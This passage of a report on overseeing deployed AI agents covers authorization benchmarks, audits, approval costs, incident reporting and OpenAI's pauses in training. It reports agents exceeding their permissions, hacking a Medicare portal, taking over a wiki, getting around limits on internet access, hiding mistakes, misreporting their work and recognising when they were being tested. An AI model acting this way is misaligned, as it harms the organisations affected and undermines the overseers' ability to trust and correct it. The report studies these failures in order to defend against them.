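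There is little direct evidence on whether routes for challenging an agent's actions work. Of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 30 clearly acknowledged effects on third parties. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about contestable AI in general, not a particular agent. They didn't count a feedback form as a clear route unless the document also described how someone would review the complaint. Their count covers only what organisations publish, so it doesn't measure how complaints turn out.

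Health insurance offers some indirect evidence. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), by the American health-policy organisation KFF, covers private insurance plans for older people. Patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, but insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of those appealed. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so this doesn't mean that 80% of all refusals were wrong. It does suggest that a review can correct many errors but miss others because nobody complains. The accounts company should therefore also check a sample of refusals that no supplier has challenged.

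A legal duty to report a mistake doesn't guarantee prompt notice. Australia's national auditor found that between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The agency also missed its own targets for telling affected people, though it improved in the first quarter of 2025–26. Most of these breaches were unrelated to AI agents, but an organisation that struggles with these notices will probably struggle with notices about agents too.

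### Repairing the cause as well as the damage

After the Medicare incident, the minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the old portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government platform, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. Moving the data addresses a weakness on the government's side and makes sense whoever tries to get in next, but only OpenAI can correct how its agents respond when a website refuses them access.

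The accounts company's head of finance has to change standing rule 7, which allowed the payment. Blocking only the criminal's account number would be too narrow a repair, because the next criminal will use another account. The team that runs the harness can then replay the false e-mail in a test environment to see whether the new rule catches it. They should also replay some genuine changes of account to see how many honest suppliers the rule would leave unpaid. Somebody also has to search the trace for earlier payments that the old rule wrongly allowed.

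### Reporting incidents to outsiders

Other organisations can learn from a mistake only if they hear about it. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published its own reporting scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on cases such as models that hid mistakes or uploaded files without permission. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

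Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed deadline. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of them, so the scheme might not have led to earlier notice. Two days after OpenAI published the scheme, an employee in the minister's office asked Services Australia which category the breach fell into. The agency's head of information security wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. An affected organisation may have good reasons for a delay, such as fixing the weakness first, but outsiders then have to wait until both parties agree to publish.

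OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring. OpenAI knew but didn't disclose it, and later said that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged some other cases only after outsiders made them public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that, according to OpenAI, the industry has no common standard for such disclosures. It adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late.

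Australia plans to replace some of this discretion with a legal duty. On 10 November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident and announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the full review has not been published. The recommendation on reporting is weaker than some headlines suggest, because it is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a reporting duty and conceded that they can currently decide for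 themselves whether to report.

A reporting duty works badly if honest reports do too much harm to the companies that make them, so the review also recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. At the accounts company, a near miss would be a changed account that the manager spots just before payment. Reporting it would do her company little harm and could warn others about the same criminal. But too much protection could let a careless developer escape penalties by reporting an incident quickly. The review also suggests considering a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, so the government will have to decide how far a prompt report reduces a company's liability.

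Enforcement also depends on someone reporting the incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the federal police did not investigate the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Pausing training

A developer can also stop training a model while looking for the cause of a problem. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, it announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and other tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributes the second pause to an agent getting around limits on its internet access during training.

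A pause prevents further incidents in the runs it covers and gives staff time to investigate. Staff still have to find past incidents and inform the organisations affected, so OpenAI still needed its review of old runs. A pause also doesn't correct models that customers already use. If a flaw in a released model had contributed to the 4,800-euro payment, the accounts agent would keep the flaw until the developer changed the model or the company switched to another.

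The value of a pause also depends on what has to change before training resumes. OpenAI said it would resume training after the September pause once it was confident it had additional safeguards, which left the decision to the company whose safeguards had failed. A stronger condition would be one that outsiders could check, such as the agents failing to get around the new limits in tests run by an independent evaluator.

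## How is a deployed agent assessed?

An evaluator who wants to know whether the accounts agent is fit for use can read its documentation, test it in a simulated company, replay its recorded runs under a new rule, or audit it while it works. These methods provide different evidence:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documentation | Which controls someone has described | Whether the controls exist and work |
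| Simulation | What the agent does in situations that are rare or dangerous | Whether it would do the same in the company's own harness |
| Replay | Which past actions a new rule would have stopped | What the agent and the staff would have done next |
| Live audit | What the agent, the harness and the staff actually do | Failures that didn't happen during the audit |

### Reading the documentation

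Shi and DiFranzo read the 63 public documents by following an action through seven stages. The table applies these stages to the 4,800-euro payment and gives the number of documents in which each was visible. At the permission stage, they looked for limits on the agent's authority, and at the action stage, for its access to tools.

| Stage | What a reader should be able to find out | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
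|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who let the agent pay invoices, and up to what amount | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| Action | Which tool call moved the money | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Trace | Which records link the request, the rule and the payment | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Approval point | What pauses the payment before it goes out | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Validation | Who checks the result, using evidence the agent didn't supply | 4 | 36 | 22 |
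| Recovery | Who can recall the payment or make up for it | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| Contestation | How the supplier can get the payment reviewed | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Strict rules are one reason the "partial" column is so large. A promise of "a human in the loop" counted as partial if the document didn't specify when the person steps in. Retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, and asking the same model again didn't automatically count as independent validation.

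The audit covered only what organisations publish, and one person rated the documents without a second rater to check the ratings. Of the documents, 46 were research papers, which have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the other 17, which include technical documentation and governance frameworks, were no better. Approval points, independent validation and contestation were each clear in one of the 17, and recovery was clear in none.

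For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agent products, using public sources and e-mails with developers. The information runs to the end of 2025, and the Index's website still presented this edition as current in June 2026. Eight of the facts concern safety, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model.

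Control features were better documented. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and ten showed detailed traces. The count of 20 is consistent with the six clear approval points in Shi and DiFranzo's audit, because a stop button that a user can press at any time is different from a pause before a particular payment. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people they are dealing with AI for 21 agents. Without that disclosure, an agent's decisions are harder to contest.

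The accounts company would probably buy its agent from an enterprise platform. Enterprise platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty. They often publish security certificates instead. HubSpot, for example, names the firm that ran a penetration test on its platform but doesn't publish the test's method or results. Staufer and colleagues didn't test any agents, so a documented stop button might not work, and a product with an empty entry might have good controls.

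Source code is stronger evidence because it determines what the software does. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) used AI coding agents to trace how tool calls are handled in 41 open-source applications and development kits that support MCP. In 32 of them, including 16 of the 25 applications, ordinary tool calls run by default without asking a person first.

An MCP server can also ask the user to confirm. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools, such as those that delete data or move money, have no server-side confirmation. When they paired a sample of these tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs enforced no human approval. One reason is that servers and applications each rely on the other to ask. The developer of one server switched off its confirmation by default, assuming that MCP applications ask the user themselves. An evaluator who read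 only that server's documentation would conclude that the agent needs the user's approval, when it may not.

These figures describe default settings, which a company can change. Closed-source products seem to do better. Adding seven of them, including Claude Code, lowered the share of unapproved pairs to 47.5%, although Yao and colleagues had to rely on documentation for these products. Defaults can also depend on whether anyone is present. The coding agent Crush asks for approval when a person is using it but approves calls automatically when it runs unattended. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, refused the test calls when nobody could approve them. If the accounts agent pays invoices overnight, the evaluator has to examine the unattended mode.

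### Testing whether an agent keeps to its permissions

A simulation can show what an agent does when nothing blocks it. AuthorizationBench, the test in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the cause, but it also posts the user's confidential code on the forum. The simulation does not block such actions, but the agent can finish the task without them.

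Four models from 2026 ran every task in three harnesses. They did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task. An evaluator who checked only for completion would have passed that 19.1%. In matched pairs of tasks, the models overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a company that tests only for attacks would miss many unauthorised actions.

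These tasks always offer a permitted way to succeed. *ScopeBench* (2026) instead uses security tasks in which an agent can reach the goal only by crossing a boundary the user has stated. Agents crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. The rate differed considerably between models with very similar capability, so a company can't infer from a model's general ability that it will respect limits.

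The results also depend on what counts as overstepping. AuthorizationBench lists forbidden actions for each task and misses any others. *OverAct* (2026) compares the tools an agent called with the smallest set it needed, a comparison that ordinary code can make without a model as judge. But the user might have welcomed an extra call, such as one that checked an invoice against the order. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a time limit, since an agent can also overstep by continuing past the period the user intended.

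Listing the permitted actions in the task makes a test easier to score, but *Overeager Coding Agents* warns that the agent then only has to match its actions to the list. Such a test can't show whether the agent would work out an unstated limit. The accounts company should therefore test the agent with the instructions it really uses, including their gaps.

### Testing whether it asks first

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether ten models ask at the right times. Each of 156 short scenarios describes a request and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one respect. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent is about to move a picture to the trash in one version and delete it permanently in the other.

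The models, most of them from 2026, matched the majority of three human raters in 50.6% to 73.4% of scenarios. This score turned out to be a poor measure of judgement. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that mostly checks for risky words, and it scored 69.1%, higher than eight of the ten models. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs, while the models' behaviour moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them. The raters were three computer-science students who often disagreed, so their majority view isn't a reliable standard either.

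All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the work than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed best with the raters, chose to ask permission in 47.5% of cases when judging. When it got the same scenarios as tasks with tools, it ended only 4.2% of them with a question to the user. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so Pochampally can't tell what caused the drop, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on asking a model what it would do.

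When Pochampally stated the rules explicitly, the three models made the right decision 97% to 100% of the time. The accounts company can use this result by telling its agent exactly when to ask, but it still needs the harness to enforce the rule for payments.

### Testing recovery

A good recovery test has to separate agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't do the task in the first place. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault. In their main experiment, the outside service carried out the request but its confirmation got lost. They calculated

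recovery rate = runs that succeeded both ways / runs that succeeded normally = 1,124 / 2,406 = 46.7%

The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions, so a test without faults would have made them look much more dependable. The main danger was repeated actions, which occurred in 53.3% of runs when the software simply tried again. In the wire-transfer task, it sent the money twice in 35% of runs, but never when every attempt carried the same key and the receiving service recognised it. Most of the other services ignored such keys, so using them in every task only reduced duplicates to 45.4%.

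The main experiment used two small Llama models from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. Sah and colleagues report that commercial models showed the same gap between normal work and recovery.

An evaluator has to check the agent's actions as well as the final state. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the final state can look correct even though the agent took an extra irreversible action. If the accounts agent pays a supplier twice and the supplier returns one payment, the final balance is right, but the company was 4,800 euros short in the meantime. In this case, the evaluator has to look at every payment the bank received.

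There is still little evidence on how well recovery works. *Always-On Agents*, the June survey of memory and state, found no shared recovery benchmark. None of the 27 works with a rollback method reported how often recovery succeeds, how much data is lost or how much time and computing it takes.

### Why scores don't carry over

In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness, 14.0% in OpenHands and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Each figure comes from 572 runs, so the gap is probably not just chance. Averaged over all four models, however, the three harnesses differed by less than two percentage points, so the result depended on the combination of model and harness rather than on the harness alone.

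The score also doesn't measure what a harness can block, because AuthorizationBench deliberately lets forbidden actions run. If a harness reliably required the manager's approval to pay a new account, even a model that overstepped in every run couldn't make the payment without it. A model with a good score could still do a lot of damage in a harness that allowed everything.

Some changes to the harness make little difference. When Sah and colleagues ran their tasks with two ways of organising the agent's loop, the recovery rates were 47.0% and 46.5%. But a company can't know in advance which changes matter, so it has to test the combination it uses.

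For this reason, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, treat trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system. They also argue that the test situations should represent real use, with extra weight on those where failure is serious:

score = Σ *w*(*s*)·*m*(*s*) / Σ *w*(*s*)

Here *m*(*s*) is the agent's result in situation *s*, from 0 to 1, and *w*(*s*) is the weight of that situation. Suppose one invoice in 100 comes with a false change of account, and the agent handles the other 99 perfectly but falls for every fraud. If each invoice has a weight of 1, the agent's score is 99/100, or 0.99. If a fraud costs 4,800 euros and an ordinary mistake costs 100, the fraud gets a weight of 48 and the score drops to 99/147, or 0.67. Qi and colleagues also report safety separately from qualities such as reliability, because an average could hide a serious weakness.

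### Replays and live audits

A replay tests a new rule on the company's own records. Suppose the accounts company is considering a rule that prompts the manager to approve every payment to an account less than 30 days old. Ordinary code applies the rule to last year's 2,000 payments and finds 40 that would have needed approval, including the fraudulent 4,800-euro payment. The manager would have had three or four extra prompts a month.

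Like Waghmare and Sufi's replay of their reversibility rules, this replay can't show whether she would have refused. It also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, such as splitting the payment or trying another tool. The replay works only if the trace contains the age of each account.

A live audit can fill some of these gaps. The auditor picks payments from the bank statement, not from the trace, and follows each one back to its approval. She can also press the stop button, submit a false invoice that the bank has agreed not to pay, and check whether staff share passwords to save time.

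An auditor's sample limits what she can conclude about rare failures. If she checks 300 randomly chosen payments and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be nearly 1%. If fraud occurs once in 2,000 payments, the sample will probably contain none, so she also needs to plant fraudulent cases. People may also be more careful during an audit than in an ordinary week.

An audit goes out of date when the company changes the model, a tool or a rule. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting evidence at six phases, from specification to monitoring, and deciding at each whether to proceed. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested this scheme in practice.

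### Outside audits of developers

New audit arrangements in the United States apply mostly to AI developers. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of large frontier developers, which train the most capable models. California's approach includes a registry of auditors. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

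Such audits could give the accounts company information it can't get for itself, like whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. But these audits, like a developer's safety case, don't cover the company's payment rules, supplier file or approval prompts. To have its deployment examined, the company would have to hire an auditor or agree to an examination by a customer or insurer.

### Assessing the accounts agent

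The company could assess its agent against the four requirements as follows. The numbers are examples, and planted payments must never move real money.

| Requirement | Test | Pass mark | Evidence kept | How it could pass without meeting the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | The auditor picks 30 payments from the bank statement and reconstructs each from the trace | All 30 lead to the origin of the account number, the rule's version and the approver | The bank's list and the 30 reconstructions | The harness enters "supplier file" as the origin of every number, even if the agent copied the number there from an e-mail |
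| Permission | The controller tries to pay a changed account by ten routes, then hides 20 false changes among the manager's normal requests over six months | No route works without approval; the manager stops at least 19 false changes and releases genuine ones within a working day | The blocked calls, the prompts as shown and her answers | The manager learns to recognise the planted invoices |
| Testing | In a copy of the system, the agent handles 40 payments, 20 of which have a hidden fault | The independent check finds all 20 faults and wrongly rejects at most one sound payment | The agent's reports, the bank's records and the list of faults | The faults are all of a kind the check already looks for, such as wrong amounts |
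| Correction | A colleague poses as an unpaid supplier and writes to the public complaints address without warning | Staff stop the agent within ten minutes of reading the message, call the bank within 30 and answer the supplier within a working day | The times of each step and the messages | Staff follow the procedure, but a job the agent scheduled keeps sending payments |

The last column lists a suggested improvement to each test. For tracing, the auditor can include a payment with an account number that she knows came from an e-mail, and check whether the trace leads back to that e-mail. For correction, she can watch the bank's test system for a day after staff have stopped the agent.

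Ordinary code will block the same request every time, so the permission test uses ten different routes rather than repeating one request 300 times. The routes could include a split payment, a retry after a timeout, a second agent, and an edit to the supplier file just before the payment. The manager's answers vary, so the number of trials matters when testing her. Even if she stops 19 of 20 false changes, her true miss rate could plausibly be more than 20%. The company could keep planting a few false changes each month to improve the estimate.

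The correction test needs two further limits, which database engineers already use. One is the time allowed to restore the supplier file, such as an hour. The other is how much recent work the company may lose in the process, such as the last 15 minutes of edits. Staff can measure both by restoring a snapshot to a test copy.

If the company later changes only the model, it should repeat all the tests in which the model acts, including those of the ten payment routes, because the new model may get around the harness in a way the old one never tried.

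## What do the requirements cost in capability?

Repeating tests takes staff time, and the controls slow the accounts agent down every day. The costs take several forms, and a measure that suits one can miss another:

| Cost | Example at the accounts company | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | A payment sits in a queue until the manager is back from lunch | Time from the request to the answer |
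| Reviewers' time | The manager reads the prompt and phones the supplier | Minutes of work per approval |
| Lost tasks | The harness blocks a genuine payment and the agent gives up | Legitimate tasks completed with and without the control |
| Computing | A classifier reads each proposed action | Tokens or money per tool call |
| Abilities given up | The agent can't pay new suppliers at all | Tasks the company no longer gives the agent |

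Reducing one burden often increases another. If the company replaces the manager with a classifier, it saves her time but spends more on computing. If the harness automatically refuses all doubtful payments, nobody has to review them, but more genuine invoices go unpaid.

### One reviewer and fifty agents

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls an hour and the harness sends 5% of them to a person, who takes 40 seconds to review each. That is 10 prompts, or 6 minutes and 40 seconds of review, per hour. Fifty such agents running at once would produce 500 prompts an hour, which take more than five and a half hours to review, so a company running them would need at least six people doing nothing but reviewing.

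Waiting grows faster than review time, because prompts arrive unevenly and form a queue. A standard formula for a single reviewer is

average wait = 40 seconds × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of her time she spends on the prompts. The formula assumes that prompts arrive at random, that some take her much longer than others, and that agents do other work while they wait, so new prompts keep coming at the same rate.

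| Agents | Prompts per hour | Share of her time | Average wait before she starts on a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11% | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 60 | 67% | 80 seconds |
| 8 | 80 | 89% | 5 minutes 20 seconds |
| 9 | 90 | 100% | Keeps growing |

These waits apply if she is at her desk. If she takes five minutes to notice each prompt, an agent with nothing else to do will wait almost an hour for every hour it runs.

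Halving the number of approval prompts saves as much review time as halving the time spent on each. But in the study of the Cumulative Consent Ledger, the quickest reviewers also approved the most unsafe actions.

The accounts agent needs far less review than this. The 30-day rule would produce 40 prompts a year. Reading them would take the manager 27 minutes in total, and making a ten-minute call about each one would bring that to about seven hours.

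### Wages and computing bills

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* found that oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of a banking agent's variable running costs, a figure Pan cited in his opinion piece. Variable costs rise with each task and exclude fixed costs, such as servers and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

If oversight makes up 72.5% of variable costs and tokens 22.5%, halving the review work cuts those costs by about 36%, while halving the token bill cuts them by about 11%. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign the work so that fewer cases need review and each review is simpler.

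McKinsey doesn't explain how it arrived at these percentages or how many banks they cover, and it sells advice on the subject. The split also depends on the task. McKinsey notes, for example, that agents that write code have high token costs. The percentage can mislead even for a single agent, because if token prices halved, oversight's share of variable costs would rise to about 82% without anyone reviewing more.

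Oversight can make up a large share of the cost of using agents and still be a small sum. In McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening a bank account, two to four teams oversee five to seven agents. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of the agents' runs in such work. The total cost per customer in the illustration still falls from $50–150 to $10–30.

Automated review also costs money. McKinsey puts the July 2026 price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about $5 per million input tokens, compared with $0.20 for an earlier lightweight model. If a classifier reads 10,000 tokens before each of the 200 tool calls, it costs $10 an hour with GPT-5.5 and 40 cents with the lightweight model. Having a person review 5% of the calls costs 3.33 euros, at a rate of 30 euros an hour. Running a powerful classifier on every call could therefore cost more than the human review, although real products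 save money by skipping harmless calls.

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on its individual and team plans for the classifier's tokens, and it now pays for the computing itself. Tests of Planarian showed that preparing to undo mistakes can also add little overhead.

### Do fewer prompts mean more finished work?

Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests than people who don't. This doesn't establish that the mode caused the difference, because early adopters may already have been more productive, or may have switched because they had a lot of routine code to write. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison. A better test would randomly assign teams to work with or without auto mode.

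Somebody also has to review the extra code. Suppose a team's engineers can review 40 changes a week and their agents used to submit 40. If the agents now submit 25% more, ten changes go unreviewed each week, and after eight weeks 80 are waiting. The team can hire reviewers, read less carefully or let the queue grow, but none of these options gives it 25% more sound software without extra spending. To measure the gain, it should count the changes that passed review and stayed in use.

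Blocking an agent's actions can delay work, but it can also prevent work from being lost. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block by the classifier. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were right. Anthropic also describes one of its own agents trying to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs). The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, but the classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this example because it went well, but one such block could save more work than is lost to thousands of short delays.

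### Restricting where data can go

Some designs prevent harmful actions by controlling how data moves through the agent. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. If the accounts agent used it, a payment would work like this:

1. One model sees only the manager's request, "Pay this week's invoices", and writes a short program that finds the invoices, reads each amount and account number, and pays.
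2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoices and e-mails and fills in the values the program asks for.
3. Ordinary code runs the program and labels every value with its origin.
4. Before each tool call, the code compares the labels with the company's rules. One rule could be that an account number from an incoming e-mail can't go into a payment without the manager's approval.

The criminal's e-mail can't add a step to the program, such as forwarding the supplier list, because the model that wrote the program never processed the e-mail. The label on the account number would also have stopped the 4,800-euro payment, which passed every check on amounts.

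CaMeL makes an agent less flexible. If the manager writes "Do whatever the supplier asks in its letter", the model responsible for planning can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the letter. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, a public test of agents under attack, CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and used more tokens. The company also has to write the rules about where data comes from. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that none of 21 products let users label data by how much they trusted it. The researchers think such labels don't match how people think about their data.

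*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general way to combine restrictions. When one agent passes work to another, the second may use only the tools that both are allowed, cannot have a larger budget than the first, and inherits any requirement to ask for approval. The combined rules should be the loosest that satisfy every separate rule, so that the agent loses no more freedom than necessary.

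In one evaluation, the software intervened in 94.8% of rule violations, and the rest went ahead. Agents completed 86.9% of tasks, but the rules didn't cause all the failures, since agents also fail tasks when nothing restricts them. To measure how much the rules reduce completion, an evaluator has to run the same legitimate tasks without them and compare.

### Does a forbidden route count as capability?

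Tripathi and colleagues also question what a fall in task completion means. An agent is capable, in the usual sense, if at least one series of actions leads it to the goal. They call it reliably capable only if every action in the run is also admissible, meaning that the rules on identity, data, tools, budget and approval allow it. In symbols, for a run τ made up of events *e*:

reliably capable: goal(τ) and admissible(*e*) for every *e* in τ

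Suppose an unrestricted agent completes 90 of 100 tasks, 17 of them by doing something forbidden, which is close to the share AuthorizationBench found among completed runs. A restricted agent completes 80 tasks, all by permitted means. The usual count includes every completed task, so the restrictions lower the total by ten. If only tasks completed by permitted means count, the restrictions raise the total from 73 to 80.

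This is a sensible way to count payments, because an agent that pays an invoice with a password it wasn't supposed to use hasn't done what the company wanted. The company wouldn't give an employee credit for speed if they did the same.

But if tasks completed by forbidden routes never count, even a foolish rule appears not to reduce capability. Suppose the company bans all payments after 3 p.m. for no good reason. An agent that pays at 4 p.m. has shown no reliable capability, and the count doesn't record that the rule delays useful payments. People also disagree about what should be admissible. In Yan's experiment, most participants allowed the unrequested call to the airport. An evaluator should therefore report all completed tasks as well as the admissible ones, and examine the rules that account for the difference.

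Tripathi and colleagues apply the same idea to spending. In their design, an agent breaks a rule if it uses up its budget without saving anything, even if it never exceeds the limit. As the money runs out, the software allows only actions that help produce something durable, such as a draft or a partial result. The agent may explore less, but the user has something to continue from.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

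An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle finishes more tasks, but it may also ignore a refusal. If a bank rejects a payment, a persistent agent might helpfully correct a badly formatted account number, but it might also look for a password and log in to the bank's website without authorisation.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help. It had also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal. But in tests it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but announced on 28 September that it would not.

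Saachi Jain of OpenAI said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Jain, the model has to stay within its limits without becoming lazy when something gets in its way.

More capable models aren't always worse at staying within their limits. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.1, was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But according to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found that in simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. Both findings can be correct, because a model may stay within its limits in office work and still exceed them when its task is to attack software.

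On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional projects. Customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new version than they would have with an October release. This delay was modest for them, but OpenAI also had to pay for the extra work on the model.

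Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety summary, which puts the new model level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agents' work. OpenAI therefore seems to have undone much of GPT-6.1's decline. But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. An accounts manager would need to know, for example, if the model had reconciled only 38 of 40 invoices because it couldn't open the other two.

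It is also uncertain how well these tests predict behaviour in real use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The tests can therefore help a company choose between models, but they can't predict how often its own agent will overstep.

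OpenAI also gave up some abilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that stricter cyber safeguards may hinder some vulnerability research and security testing. A specialist testing her own employer's defences may therefore lose a useful tool. Bloomberg adds that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. This should prevent further break-ins from training runs, but presumably also makes it harder to train the models on live websites.

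### When limits let an agent do more

If an agent stops for permission one hour into an eight-hour overnight run and nobody is awake to approve, it loses the other seven hours. An agent in a sandbox can work through the night without asking, because it can change only a copy of the company's files. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the finished changes in the morning. Being able to undo changes also lets an agent try repairs that might fail, as the cloud-repair agents in STRATUS did.

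Asking a question can also save work. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which agents that could ask users to clarify underspecified tasks succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that couldn't. A clarifying question is different from a request for permission, but taking 40 seconds of the manager's time is worthwhile if it stops the agent from spending an hour on the wrong set of invoices.

A clearly scoped instruction can replace some of these questions. If the manager writes "Pay the invoices dated this week, only to accounts in the supplier file, and don't cancel anything", the agent can pay most of them without interrupting her. She spends a little longer writing the instruction, and the harness can enforce the restriction to accounts in the supplier file.

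### How much approval to require

The strictest position is that a person should approve every consequential action. Wang and colleagues make the best case for involving people in such decisions, arguing that only the user knows what she wants, that her request rarely contains all of it, and that no model can supply what she left out. They also admit that approval is burdensome, since a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. Full approval suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as sending a payment to an account whose details have changed, giving someone administrator rights or sending a dismissal letter. With 50 busy agents, full approval would create the queue described above and tire the reviewers.

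In The Business Times, Pan proposes that an agent assemble documents on its own within narrow permissions while people decide the riskier cases, which amounts to approval by exception. This suits work such as paying invoices, where there are many similar cases and ordinary code can recognise the unusual ones. Its weakness, as with the 5,000-euro rule, is that somebody has to think of the exceptions in advance.

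Pan wants banks to gather evidence on which approvals catch problems and which only add delay. The accounts company could record how often each kind of prompt leads the manager to change or stop a payment. It shouldn't drop a prompt just because she rarely refuses, since fraud may come up only once in 2,000 payments.

Developers can also rely on fixed technical limits, such as a sandbox with read-only data or a small budget, and let the agent act within them while seldom asking for permission. This suits writing code in a separate copy, analysing data and drafting letters, because a person can inspect the result before it affects anything outside the sandbox. Wang and colleagues describe Codex's container, which has no network access, as safe but obstructive.

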